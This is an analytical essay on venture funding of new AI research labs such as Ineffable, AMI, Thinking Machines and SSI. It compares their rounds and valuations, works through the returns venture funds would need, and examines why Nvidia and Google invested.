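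Only the valuations of Ineffable, Thinking Machines and AMI are clearly labeled pre-money or post-money, so the share that investors bought in the other labs is slightly uncertain. If Flapping Airplanes' $6 billion valuation includes the new $1 billion, the October investors own 16.7% of the company, and if it doesn't, they own 14.3%.

SSI's figures need the most care. Clark wrote that it had raised $3 billion by January 2026, and Radical Ventures dates the first $1 billion to 2024, which leaves about $2 billion for 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI but did not disclose the amount or the valuation. Bloomberg put the amount at $5 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), which is consistent with FutureSearch's estimate that SSI has raised about $8 billion in total. Rojas (2026), in *A San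 Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, attributes the whole $8 billion to Nvidia, at a valuation of $32 billion. That is almost certainly a mistake, since SSI raised $3 billion of it before the Nvidia deal and the $32 billion valuation dates from 2025.

Nvidia took part in six of the following seven rounds.

| Round | Led by | Nvidia | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable, April 2026 | Sequoia, Lightspeed | Yes | Yes |
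| AMI, March 2026 | Bezos Expeditions, Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital | Yes | Not named |
| SSI, July 2026 | Nvidia | Yes | Not named |
| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | Not named |
| Flapping Airplanes, October 2026 | Index Ventures, Lux Capital | Yes | Through GV, Alphabet's venture arm |
| Noeri, November 2026 | Menlo Ventures | Yes | Not named |
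| Adaption Labs, February 2026 | Emergence Capital | Not named | Not named |

Seven rounds are too few to give a reliable rate, but Radical Ventures looked at a much larger set of AI model companies and found that Nvidia had invested more actively than any venture capital firm.

### AMI, Thinking Machines and Adaption Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, arguing that the leading AI companies would reach a dead end by concentrating on language models, and founded AMI in Paris the next month. AMI announced its round less than three months after its founding. The investors bought about 22.7% of the company. Five firms led the round together, compared with two for Ineffable, and they put in an average of at most $206 million each. Samsung and Nvidia also invested.

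AMI doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Spread over that time, the $1.03 billion would come to roughly $200 million a year. That is plenty for small experiments like LeWorldModel but very little compared with what the leading labs spend, so AMI will probably have to raise more money with only research results to show investors. Its first partner, Nabla, makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. But AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, also leads Nabla, so the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand.

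Thinking Machines, which works on language models, had raised almost twice as much eight months earlier. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Nvidia's rival AMD, the software company ServiceNow and the trading firm Jane Street, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025). Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, also lists the government of Albania, where Murati was born.

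Thinking Machines' valuation probably didn't rise between the $10 billion discussed earlier and the $12 billion the company later confirmed, although SiliconANGLE wrote that it had "shot up." Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave $10 billion as the value before the investment, and adding the $2 billion invested gives $12 billion.

Thinking Machines Lab's next round has been under discussion for more than a year. In November 2025, Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was in early talks at a valuation of about $50 billion, and that some sources expected as much as $60 billion. By then one founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta, and in January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026)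 announced "a significant investment" from Nvidia, of undisclosed size, and a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The company released its language model, Inkling, in July. Inkling's design draws on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the later stages of its training used data generated by another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 董 in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*. Thinking Machines is clearly building on the standard methods rather than looking for alternatives. It also isn't trying to make money from Inkling. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's revenue comes from Tinker, its service for adapting models, which the hedge fund Bridgewater uses to improve results on financial tasks. According to Rojas, annualised revenue had passed $100 million by September.

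That month, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating a round of $1 billion or more at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) explains that The Information then changed the sum to $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, but that most other outlets had already copied the first figure. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. As a shareholder, the firm gains from a high valuation, though it also has good reason not to mislead those investors.

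Thinking Machines still hadn't closed its round on 6 November, when *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that the round was in preparation and that a third of the team had left. On the reported terms, new investors would get between 11% and 13% of the company. The valuation would be up to 400 times annual revenue, but well below the $50 billion to $60 billion discussed a year earlier. Including reported talks in a funding total would credit Thinking Machines with billions of dollars it had not received.

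Adaption Labs raised a much smaller sum, $50 million, from Emergence Capital, Mozilla Ventures and five other investors, and declined to give a valuation. The amount fits its method, which leaves a model's core weights alone and so can avoid most of the cost of pretraining. Hooker told Kahn that pretraining is the most expensive use of computing power, and that computing done while a model answers a question gives far more for the money. Adaption planned to spend the $50 million on researchers, engineers and designers who would find alternatives to the usual chat box.

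Hooker had argued for years that small, adaptable systems can do the work of large ones. In a 2020 paper, "The Hardware Lottery", she wrote that AI ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips, not because they are better. Adaption may be able to do a lot with $50 million if she is right about small systems, but it can't afford to build large ones if she is wrong.

Ineffable raised 22 times as much as Adaption, partly because its method costs more. A system that has to learn everything from scratch in simulated worlds needs far more computing power than one that adjusts an existing model. Funding totals therefore exaggerate investors' confidence in expensive methods compared with cheap ones.

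### Was Ineffable's seed round a record?

Ineffable's seed round was the largest in Europe, but Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion nine months earlier. Fortune (2025) called the Thinking Machines round the largest seed round in the history of venture capital. SiliconANGLE called it "likely to be one of the largest" ever disclosed, a safer claim because private companies don't have to announce what they raise.

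| | Thinking Machines | Ineffable | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | April 2026 | March 2026 |
| Raised | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $10.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $12.0 billion | $5.1 billion | $4.53 billion |
| Share sold | 16.7% | 21.6% | 22.7% |

Ineffable raised 55% as much as Thinking Machines and gave up a larger share of the company, so the lab that stayed with language models got better terms. This is only weak evidence of what investors thought of the two methods, because the founders, countries and market conditions also differed.

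Which company holds the record for the largest seed round depends heavily on which rounds count as "seed". Flapping Airplanes had already raised $180 million in January, so its $1 billion round in October was a Series A, the usual name for the round after the seed. Ineffable had also taken money before its seed round, from Flying Fish, but evidently treated that as part of the same stage. Discovery Loop's reported $1.2 billion round was also a seed round, so by December 2026 Ineffable's was at best the third largest in the world.

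Very large seed rounds have also become common. Crunchbase News counted 27 seed rounds of more than $100 million announced since the beginning of 2025. At least 12 came in the six months to March 2026, according to Pipeline Road, and most of the companies that raised them worked on AI for the physical world. Some very large rounds went to companies that weren't neolabs. Fortune's examples included Merge Labs, Sam Altman's brain-computer interface company, which raised $252 million.

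### Radical's $40 billion and NEA's $1.68 trillion

Two venture firms have published totals for neolabs as a group. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised more than $40 billion. *The Rise of NeoLabs*, by Kotite and Rosenberg, gives 2024 as the starting year for that total.

Most of that money is very recent. Radical compares it with the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT. The neolabs, it reports, raised about seven times as much in the last year, and nearly five times as much in the last two quarters:

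- Last year: 7 × $5.3 billion ≈ $37 billion
- Last two quarters: a little under 5 × $5.3 billion ≈ $26 billion

About nine-tenths of the money arrived within a year, and about two-thirds within six months. Since Radical published its count, around June 2026, SSI, Discovery Loop, Flapping Airplanes and Noeri have together raised about another $7.3 billion, if the reported figures for SSI and Discovery Loop are right.

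Radical assigns $15 billion to labs that seek general intelligence. As a rough check, the table of closed rounds shows about $9.9 billion raised up to June 2026 by SSI (including its first $1 billion, from 2024), Thinking Machines, Reflection, Ineffable, AMI, Humans&, Flapping Airplanes, Adaption and Inception. World Labs, Recursive and the rest would need to have raised the other $5 billion, which is plausible. The remaining $25 billion of Radical's total presumably went to labs with narrower aims, in fields such as biology.

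All these sums are small compared with the leading labs' funding. Radical counts nearly $400 billion raised by what it calls the frontier labs, ten times the neolab total. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Elon Musk's xAI was raising $20 billion in a single round, half the combined total for the neolabs in Radical's count.

NEA's figure is much larger because it measures something else. Joshi and colleagues put the combined private valuation of AI research labs at about $1.68 trillion in June 2026, with 93.6% of it in "frontier generalists":

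- Frontier generalists: 93.6% × $1,680 billion ≈ $1,572 billion
- Everyone else: 6.4% × $1,680 billion ≈ $108 billion

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI make up almost all of the first group. SSI is an odd fit because its last known valuation, $32 billion, is about 2% of the total. The other three account for nearly all the value.

The $108 billion is an unreliable measure of the neolabs' total value. NEA's directory lists Humans& as a frontier generalist, so the figure leaves out both Humans& and SSI, two of the best-known neolabs. Including them would raise it to about $144 billion. The figure also includes companies in robotics, voice and biotechnology that may not be neolabs by any ordinary definition.

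Money raised is cash that a company has received or will receive, while a valuation also applies the latest share price to shares for which founders and employees paid little. The $108 billion of value therefore doesn't mean that investors have nearly tripled the $40 billion raised. Between January and October 2026, for example, Flapping Airplanes' valuation rose by $4.5 billion, from $1.5 billion to $6 billion, but investors put in only $1 billion of new money. Most of the increase came from applying a higher price to existing shares.

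The table gives both a valuation and the amount raised for seven labs (SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, Flapping Airplanes, Ineffable, AMI and Humans&). Their valuations total about $72 billion, almost seven times the roughly $10.8 billion they raised, excluding Nvidia's 2026 investments in SSI and Thinking Machines. At that ratio, Radical's $40 billion of funding would imply about $270 billion in valuations, far more than NEA's $108 billion. The ratio is probably lower for specialised labs, but a gap this large suggests that Radical and NEA are counting quite different sets of companies.

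Another problem with adding up valuations is that they come from different dates. SSI's $32 billion valuation was more than a year old when NEA published its total. A lab that hasn't raised money lately keeps its old valuation even if no one would pay it now, so a sum like NEA's is slow to reflect bad news.

Radical and NEA both own shares in companies they count. Radical lists 15 AI model companies among its investments, including World Labs, Periodic, Ricursive and Inherent. NEA has backed World Labs, Sakana AI in Tokyo and the materials company CuspAI, and it joined Noeri's round in November. Radical gains if neolabs look like a large, fast-growing group that founders and other investors should join. NEA argues that the generalists have absorbed nearly all the money and that specialised labs, the kind it wants to fund, are the better opportunity. Both firms chose categories that suit their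 case, though this doesn't make their figures wrong.

Radical counts 13 model companies in North America and Europe that have raised at least $1 billion in one round since the start of 2025, and writes that the United States accounts for the majority. But it names seven from Canada, Britain and continental Europe, which leaves six, so the American majority can only be in the amount of money raised.

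The data firm PitchBook, which Clark cites, found that American AI startups raised $222 billion in 2025. S&P Global Market Intelligence counted $217.7 billion for generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, double its figure for all of 2025. If Radical's last two quarters were roughly the same six months, neolabs received about 12% of that money. PitchBook's total for 2025 is about twice S&P's, even though it covers only the United States, so these totals also depend heavily on what counts as an AI company. These independent figures make Radical's total look reasonable in scale but can't confirm it, because neither firm separates out neolabs.

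Rojas's article gives the only count of neolabs that might be independent, 29 labs founded since June 2024 that have raised $23 billion, but cites no source for it. Rojas also attributes Radical's figures, "more than 40 labs and over $40 billion", to an unnamed analysis, and then says Radical's own count was smaller. The $23 billion may be right, since leaving out older labs would lower the total, but it isn't reliable enough to draw conclusions from.

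### How much went to alternatives to language models

As a rough estimate based on the closed rounds in the first table, 12 labs raised $16.5 billion in 2025 and 2026. This leaves out the $775 million that Unconventional AI and Ricursive raised, because they work on chips, which could run language models or something else.

| Group | Labs | Raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly depart from language models | Ineffable, AMI | $2.13 billion | 13% |
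| Work mainly with language models | Thinking Machines, Reflection, Discovery Loop, Humans&, Noeri, Adaption, Inception | $5.89 billion | 36% |
| Unknown or mixed | SSI, Flapping Airplanes, Periodic | $8.48 billion | 51% |

The calculation uses the reported figures of $5 billion for SSI and $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, and counts nothing for Nvidia's undisclosed investment in Thinking Machines. It treats Inception as a language-model company because its diffusion models learn from the same kind of data as other language models, though they generate text differently. Placing Humans& and Discovery Loop in the same group is a judgement call, because both companies have disclosed little.

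The share that went to alternatives is 13% if none of the uncertain money went to them and 64% if all of it did. That range is too wide to be very useful, mainly because SSI raised $7 billion of the $16.5 billion and outsiders don't know what it is building.

Excluding SSI, the labs raised $9.5 billion, of which 22% went to Ineffable and AMI. Counting Flapping Airplanes and Periodic as alternatives too would raise the share to 38%, but that is generous, because Flapping Airplanes mainly wants models that need less data and Periodic wants to automate science. Including the missing labs would probably increase the share, since World Labs builds world models. For example, an extra $1 billion for world models would raise the 22% to 30%.

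Between a quarter and a third of the money with a known purpose therefore probably went to labs that depart from language models. If Thinking Machines closes its round at $5 billion and nothing else changes, the 22% will fall to 15%.

The remaining $25 billion in Radical's count, which went to narrower labs, doesn't belong in this estimate, because someone can invest in a protein model, for example, without believing that language models are about to stop improving.

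## Why venture funds pay billions before there is a product

In February 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked why investors kept funding AI developers that had no product. In August 2023, her newsletter had set out the case against investing in makers of language models, and much of it seemed to have come true. Cheap models from DeepSeek and others were threatening the margins of anyone who sold access to a model.

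The funds have since explained their reasoning in essays and interviews. They argue that a fund can lose money on nearly every lab and still come out ahead if one becomes the next OpenAI. They think the odds are good enough because new teams have matched the strongest models before, the leading labs can't easily change method, and very few people could build something better. They also expect that someone will want to buy a failed lab's team.

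### One success can repay a whole fund

A venture fund raises money from pension funds, universities and other institutions, invests it over several years, and usually has about ten years to return it with a profit. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs to fall short of the frontier but thinks one that reaches it could justify a whole portfolio.

This makes a common criticism of neolabs weaker than it sounds, because a fund could agree with it and still invest. In Kate Clark's article, which Low reprinted, Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital said that the "vast majority" of neolabs won't make the technical leap they need, and that a lab whose model is only slightly better than the alternatives doesn't matter. But a fund needs to know whether a given lab's chance of making that leap is nearer 1% or 10%, and Garg didn't give a number.

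Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation allows a rough estimate of the chance of success an investor needs. The other inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a fund invests $51 million for 1% of the company. Ineffable will probably need more money, and each new round creates new shares, so suppose the fund's stake has halved to 0.5% by the time it sells. To make ten times its money, the fund needs that stake to be worth $510 million, which means the company has to be worth $102 billion.

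Now suppose that success means a company worth $500 billion and failure means nothing. On success the fund gets $2.5 billion, about 49 times its investment. If p is the chance of success, the fund breaks even on average when

p × 49 = 1

so p has to be about 2%. But getting its money back after seven years would be a poor result for a fund, and Joshi and colleagues think investors in neolabs must be comfortable waiting five to seven years for any commercial signal at all. A fund that wants 25% a year for seven years needs an average of 1.25⁷, or about 4.8, times its money. That raises p to about 10%.

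| Company's value if it succeeds | Fund's return on success | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for 25% a year over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 4.9 times | 20% | 97% |
| $102 billion | 10 times | 10% | 48% |
| $500 billion | 49 times | 2% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 98 times | 1% | 5% |

The $50 billion outcome in the top row would be an enormous success by normal standards, but at this price a fund with a 25% target would have to be nearly certain of it. So the deal makes sense only to someone who thinks Ineffable could become one of the largest companies in AI.

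Assuming that later rounds only halve the fund's share is fairly generous. Radical's best case involves raising tens of billions of dollars, and it reports that computing typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending. If later rounds cut the fund's share to a quarter of its original size, every percentage in the last two columns doubles, and some of the targets become impossible. The entry price matters just as much. At Safe Superintelligence's (SSI's) $32 billion valuation, the same $500 billion outcome would need a 13% chance of happening for the fund to break even and a 61% chance for it to earn 25% a year, though a more mature lab might expect less dilution.

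Funds spread their money over many labs to raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If twenty investments were independent and each had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 33%. With a 10% chance each, it would be 88%. The investments aren't independent, however, because most of the labs that bet against the leading labs' present method will fail together if that method keeps working. Backing more of them improves a fund's chance of picking the right alternative, but this only helps if an alternative is needed.

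The odds for each neolab also have to be plausible when added together. Radical counts eight neolabs that have raised at least $1 billion in one round since the start of 2025. If each had a 10% chance of reaching $500 billion, the average number of winners would be 0.8, which is ambitious but plausible. If all 40 or so neolabs had the same chance, there would be about four winners on average, worth $2 trillion together. That is more than the $1.68 trillion at which Joshi and colleagues valued every AI research lab in June 2026. Some of these investors must be too optimistic, even if the best bets are good.

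A fund can look successful well before any of this is settled. Stanciuc put Flapping Airplanes at four times its January value after the October round. If the $6 billion includes the new $1 billion, the older shares were worth $5 billion, or about 3.3 times their January value. That gain is only on paper, but the January investors can show it to the institutions they hope will put money into their next fund. Most venture firms also collect an annual fee on the money they manage, whatever the results. The partners still make most of their money from real profits if things go well, so I wouldn't dismiss their optimism as salesmanship. But a high price is weaker evidence that they believe in the company than it would be if they were investing only their own money.

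### New teams have reached the frontier before

Radical calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" that venture firms cite when they decide to invest. The two companies show that a lab can succeed, but not how often labs do. To estimate the odds, an investor also has to count the failed attempts, which people tend to forget. Radical itself names Magic and Poolside as labs that the leaders overtook. Both lost ground in AI for programming to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

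OpenAI and Anthropic also succeeded under easier conditions. Both started before ChatGPT, when no AI company had large revenue from language models. A new lab today faces rivals with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

Anthropic is the better precedent for labs like Reflection and Thinking Machines, which also use the standard methods. Its founders left OpenAI convinced that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better, and they were right. Its success is weak evidence of how a lab that rejects those methods will do.

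OpenAI is closer to Ineffable's situation, because nobody had proved its approach when it began. But by Radical's account, it explored more broadly for a few years before it committed to scaling up one kind of network. Some of that early work, such as the robot hand, was reinforcement learning in simulation. An investor could fairly conclude that a good team matters more than its first idea. That is less reassuring about Ineffable, which has built its identity on leaving out human data. If Silver dropped that idea for language models, he would be starting many years after his competitors.

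### The leading labs can't easily change method

A company with a popular language model has good reason to use its next batch of chips to train a better one. Joshi and colleagues argue that the next jump in performance will take a continuous training run of more than nine months, with the flagship model frozen in the meantime. If so, a leading lab would be even less willing to commit that much computing to a method that might not work, while a startup has no flagship model to protect.

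Some very senior people have chosen to leave Google. According to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026), the founders of Discovery Loop include Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, and Gemini lost both of its co-leads on the day Google named a new head for Gemini 4. Few people have had more influence over Google's research. Their departure doesn't prove that Google was blocking their ideas, since founders also leave for independence and a larger share of the profits.

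The leading labs are more flexible than this argument implies, since between them they already work on diffusion, world models and automated research. These projects may get a small share of the computing power, but they give each company staff who could expand the work quickly if a rival showed that the approach works.

Copying is therefore the bigger worry. Joshi and colleagues point out that developers of open models have reproduced every architectural advance of the last three years. They use this to argue against paying hundreds of billions for a leading lab, but it applies equally to a neolab with a breakthrough. Once a paper or product reveals what works, companies with far more chips can try it too. Ineffable would have some protection if its advantage lay in simulated worlds that took years to build. A leading lab that didn't want to wait might prefer to buy the company, which would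 be a good outcome for Ineffable's investors.

### The right researchers are rare

Index Ventures calls Ineffable "the ultimate people bet", on a founder whose goal "can't even be fully described". Clark reported that chief executives of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts. At $300 million each, Ineffable's $4.0 billion pre-money valuation would pay for about 13 people. Silver and the six people the company now calls cofounders would account for $2.1 billion, generously assuming all seven could get that price. The remaining $1.9 billion has to reflect hope that the research will work.

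Investors also disagree about who is rare. Flapping Airplanes avoids hiring the most famous researchers. In January it had 11 employees, including a 21-year-old cofounder and an 18-year-old high-school student. David Cahn of Sequoia, who backed it, told Clark that people in their mid-twenties have historically done the best science. Yet Sequoia and Index also backed Ineffable, whose founder is about 50. Both kinds of talent may be scarce, but if a student and a veteran professor can each justify a valuation in the billions, rarity explains less of these valuations than the investors imply. Radical counts more than 40 founders from DeepMind alone.

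The larger problem is that researchers can leave. If one of them accepts a $300 million offer from Meta, the researcher gets the money and the investors get nothing. Dave Munichiello of GV, Alphabet's venture arm, told Clark that he wants to know whether founders are "in it for 10 years" or have four houses to pay for. Silver has promised to give away what he makes from his shares, so higher pay elsewhere is less likely to tempt him, but he also has less to gain personally from staying if the shares rise in value.

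### A failed lab still has a team to sell

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company or it shuts down. In the most common version, investors can take either that money or their percentage of the sale price.

Ineffable hasn't published its terms. The April investors paid $1.1 billion for 21.6% of the company. If they have this version, they would take the $1.1 billion refund in a $2 billion sale, because their share would be worth only $431 million. That would leave $900 million for everyone else. In a sale above $5.1 billion, their share would be worth more than the refund.

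Later rounds can weaken this protection. Suppose Ineffable raised another $3.3 billion and then sold itself for $2.2 billion. If all the investors ranked equally, each would get half their money back. If the later investors had insisted on being paid first, as they sometimes do when a company is struggling, the April investors would get nothing.

An acquihire, a deal made mainly to obtain a startup's staff, can avoid the preference. The buyer can offer jobs to the staff without buying the company and, if it wants the technology too, pay the company for a licence. Investors' contracts often treat an exclusive licence of all the technology as a sale, but a non-exclusive one may not trigger the preference. If it doesn't, the fee belongs to the company, and investors receive money from it only if the company pays it out. Radical warns that such deals can limit what investors receive or leave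 them out, and that regulators are scrutinizing these deals more closely.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI is the classic case. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a $4 billion valuation. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and nearly all of its 70 staff, and paid $650 million for a licence. Inflection used the money to repay investors. The fee was half the size of the 2023 round, so it couldn't have repaid everyone by itself, but Inflection may well have had cash left over. The investors got some money back but lost the chance of the huge success they had paid for. Britain's competition regulator ruled that the deal was a merger but cleared it because Inflection had so few users in the UK.

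### What has happened to neolabs so far

The two clearest exits of 2026 were good, but neither rescued a struggling lab. Prior Labs, for example, already had a working model when SAP bought it. SAP committed €1 billion or more, but shareholders may have received less, since such a commitment can include money to run the lab afterwards.

AMD's purchase of World Labs was much larger, at about $8.2 billion in shares. World Labs had raised $1 billion in February. Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026) gives no official valuation for that round but cites a Bloomberg report of talks at about $5 billion. At a final valuation of $5 billion, the February investors would have received 1.64 times their investment if that figure included the new money, or 1.37 times if it didn't. Either is an excellent return in less than a year, but far below the 49 times in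 the Ineffable example, and one or two such exits wouldn't repay a fund full of failures. Investors who bought in 2024 presumably did much better.

World Labs had working products, and its buyer, AMD, knew it well. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, reports that the two companies had worked together since 2025 on running World Labs' models on AMD's chips, and that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was an early investor. Dina (2026), in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*, adds that Li and her cofounders will keep leading the research team inside AMD. AMD hopes their knowledge of where models are heading will help it plan its chips. The deal is good evidence that a strong team can be worth billions to a company that isn't a leading lab, which eases Radical's worry that the natural buyers are running out. It is much weaker evidence of what a team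 would be worth if its research had failed.

Hornstein's *Oura, World Labs Show Divergence in VC Exits* describes 2026 as a great year for venture exits, as long as they are acquisitions. Investors therefore depend on a fairly small number of buyers, because most acquirers can't afford a company worth $102 billion.

By November, three founders and a third of the team had left Thinking Machines, and Стаценко reported that some of them went to Meta. The company's investors received no disclosed compensation for these departures. Even so, the $40 billion price under discussion was more than three times the July 2025 price, perhaps because the company by then had a product that sold.

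That $40 billion was below the $50 billion discussed a year earlier, but it wasn't a price cut in the usual sense, because nobody had bought shares at $50 billion. It is also an uncertain sign of confidence, because existing shareholders have reasons to support a high price that new investors don't. According to The Information, Accel, which was in talks to lead the round, and Nvidia, which might supply half the money, both already owned shares.

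As of early December 2026, no prominent neolab is known to have shut down or closed a round at a lower valuation. This is only mildly encouraging, because most of these companies are less than three years old and recently raised enough to last for years, and private companies don't have to announce bad news. Radical's worst case is a slow decline in which money and confidence run out, staff leave for much better pay, and the valuation is too high for anyone to arrange a modest sale.

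Even a full refund would help a fund with a high target return very little. In the $500 billion example, if the fund got all its money back after seven years whenever Ineffable failed, the chance of success it needs to earn 25% a year would fall from 10% to about 8%. The refund would fully protect a fund that only wanted to break even, but venture funds raise money by promising more than that. The team's value therefore reassures investors more than it persuades them to invest, and the case for paying $5.1 billion still depends on the odds of a very large success.

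### Whether an entrant can catch up

Those odds depend partly on how fast the leading labs are moving. For a lab that competes with them directly, the time needed to catch up is

gap ÷ (entrant's speed − leaders' speed)

where the gap is in years of progress at the leaders' present speed, which counts as 1. A lab that is two years behind and improves 1.5 times as fast needs 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 years, comfortably within a fund's lifetime. If the leaders speed up by a quarter, it needs 8 years. If they speed up by half, it never catches up. A modest acceleration by the leaders can thus ruin an investment that looked sensible when the fund made it, and accelerating is exactly what OpenAI and Anthropic hope to do by automating their research.

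Direct competitors have had poor results so far. Neither Reflection's Beam 1.0 nor Thinking Machines' Inkling came near the top. Thinking Machines admitted in July that Inkling wasn't the best model available. According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), it built the model for companies to adapt to their own needs. This is a sensible way to avoid competing for the best model and may earn a good return, but it isn't the path to the frontier that investors describe when they cite OpenAI.

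Seven months after raising $1 billion, Li explained World Labs' sale by arguing that AI without a dedicated hardware effort is "hobbled in efficiency". Radical thinks the real constraint on neolabs is now guaranteed access to computing over several years, rather than money. If that's right, even a very large round gives a lab less independence than it seems to.

Ineffable is taking a different route from the labs that build language models, so a low score on today's tests wouldn't count against it. But FutureSearch expects Ineffable's first public result in about 2028, and systems built on language models are already solving major open problems in mathematics. If those systems make many of the discoveries Ineffable promises, a working superlearner could still arrive too late to be worth $500 billion. If it were worth $102 billion instead, a fund would need a 48% chance of success, rather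 than 10%, for an expected return of 25% a year.

Faster progress could help Ineffable as well, because its engineers can use the leading labs' released models to write code and build simulators. If language models stall, a working alternative would become far more valuable. For a fund that also owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, a stake in Ineffable is therefore partly insurance, since it would pay best in the circumstances that hurt the fund's larger holdings. Such a fund might reasonably accept worse odds than the minimum in the table.

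## Why Nvidia, Google and the British state invested

Nvidia, Google and the British state could also accept worse odds than an ordinary venture fund, because each could gain from Ineffable even if its shares never paid off. Nvidia sells AI chips, Google rents out computing power, and British ministers want AI companies to stay in Britain. These interests may not fully explain the investments. Nvidia and Google have said little about why they bought shares in Ineffable, and some of these motives fit the facts better than others.

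### Nvidia's engineering agreement

In early May 2026, about a week after Ineffable announced its funding, Nvidia said that engineers from the two companies would work together on computing systems for large-scale reinforcement learning. They would start on Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's main AI hardware at the time, and would be among the first to try its successor, Vera Rubin. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the companies would "codesign the infrastructure". Nvidia didn't give a price or number of chips in the announcement, or mention that it owned shares in Ineffable.

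Nvidia's technical argument is that reinforcement learning creates its own data during training. In pretraining, the developer collects the data beforehand and the chips work through it in batches. Most of the chips do similar calculations, and engineers can plan the traffic between them in advance. A reinforcement learner that starts from scratch has no data until it acts, so training has to repeat a loop:

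1. The agent's network chooses an action.
2. The simulator works out what happens next.
3. A program scores the result.
4. Training adjusts the network and sends the new version to the chips that run the agent.

Each step can delay the others. Suppose a chip takes 5 milliseconds to choose an action, and the simulator then takes 20 milliseconds to work out the consequences. With one simulated world, the chip is idle 80% of the time. Five worlds taking turns would keep the chip busy, but then five simulators have to keep pace with it, and a delay in any of them leaves the chip waiting.

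The fourth step also requires moving a lot of data. A network with 10 billion settings, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, so sending a new copy to 1,000 machines every minute means moving 20 terabytes a minute. Engineers can send copies less often, but then the agents gather experience with an outdated network, and that experience is usually less useful for training. This is why Nvidia expects reinforcement learning to strain the links between chips, memory speed, and "serving" (running a network to get its outputs) in ways that pretraining doesn't.

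The leading labs have many of the same problems, because they use reinforcement learning too. Ineffable differs mainly in the kind of experience its system will learn from. Nvidia expects that experience to be "quite distinct from human language" and thinks it may need new network designs and training algorithms. If simulated worlds become a major use of AI, hardware tuned for text may be badly balanced for them. That gives the two companies' engineers a good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia bought shares, since a chipmaker can work closely with a customer without owning any of it.

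### What Nvidia gains from owning shares

Nvidia has told its shareholders that its startup investments in general are meant to support its own technical plans and the wider AI industry. In the fiscal year to January 2026, it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, mainly to support young startups. These startups included AI model makers that buy Nvidia's products directly or through cloud companies. Nvidia warned that some of them might not become profitable soon, if ever, and that it might get no return.

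These investments have grown quickly. Nvidia's net additions to its private shareholdings were $1.3 billion in the previous fiscal year. By 26 April 2026, according to its balance sheet, Nvidia's securities with no public market were worth $43.4 billion, nearly double the $22.3 billion of three months earlier. Ineffable announced its round the next day but seems to have issued shares in several lots, so the $43.4 billion may or may not include Nvidia's stake. At the reported minimum of $250 million, the stake would equal about 0.6% of that amount.

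Future chip sales are the most obvious motive. Thinking Machines announced Nvidia's investment alongside a plan to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, and Ineffable has agreed to rent a large cluster of Nvidia chips from Google. Radical Ventures writes that venture money alone rarely covers the computing a frontier lab needs, so deals with chipmakers and cloud companies have become a standard part of neolab funding.

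The prospect of selling chips explains Nvidia's investment only if Ineffable would otherwise have bought fewer chips or bought them from someone else. Without Nvidia's money, Ineffable would still have had about $850 million, enough to rent plenty of Nvidia chips. The sales motive is more convincing if Ineffable was seriously considering Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Silver knows them well, since AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 of them. By investing early and offering its engineers' help, Nvidia may have kept Ineffable, a likely TPU customer, from choosing them. Neither company has confirmed this, but it would explain the investment better than a general wish to sell chips.

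Nvidia may also have invested to learn about new workloads early, a motive closer to one it has stated. It wrote that the goal of the joint work was to understand what hardware and software AI will need as the field moves "beyond human data". Chips take years to design, so a company that waits for a new method to become popular will be late. Google DeepMind, the lab with the longest record in reinforcement learning, does most of its research on Google's TPUs, so Nvidia presumably learns less from it than from labs that use Nvidia chips. Ineffable's former DeepMind researchers could help Nvidia learn some of what it misses. That knowledge could be valuable even if the superlearner fails, as long as other labs adopt some of the same methods.

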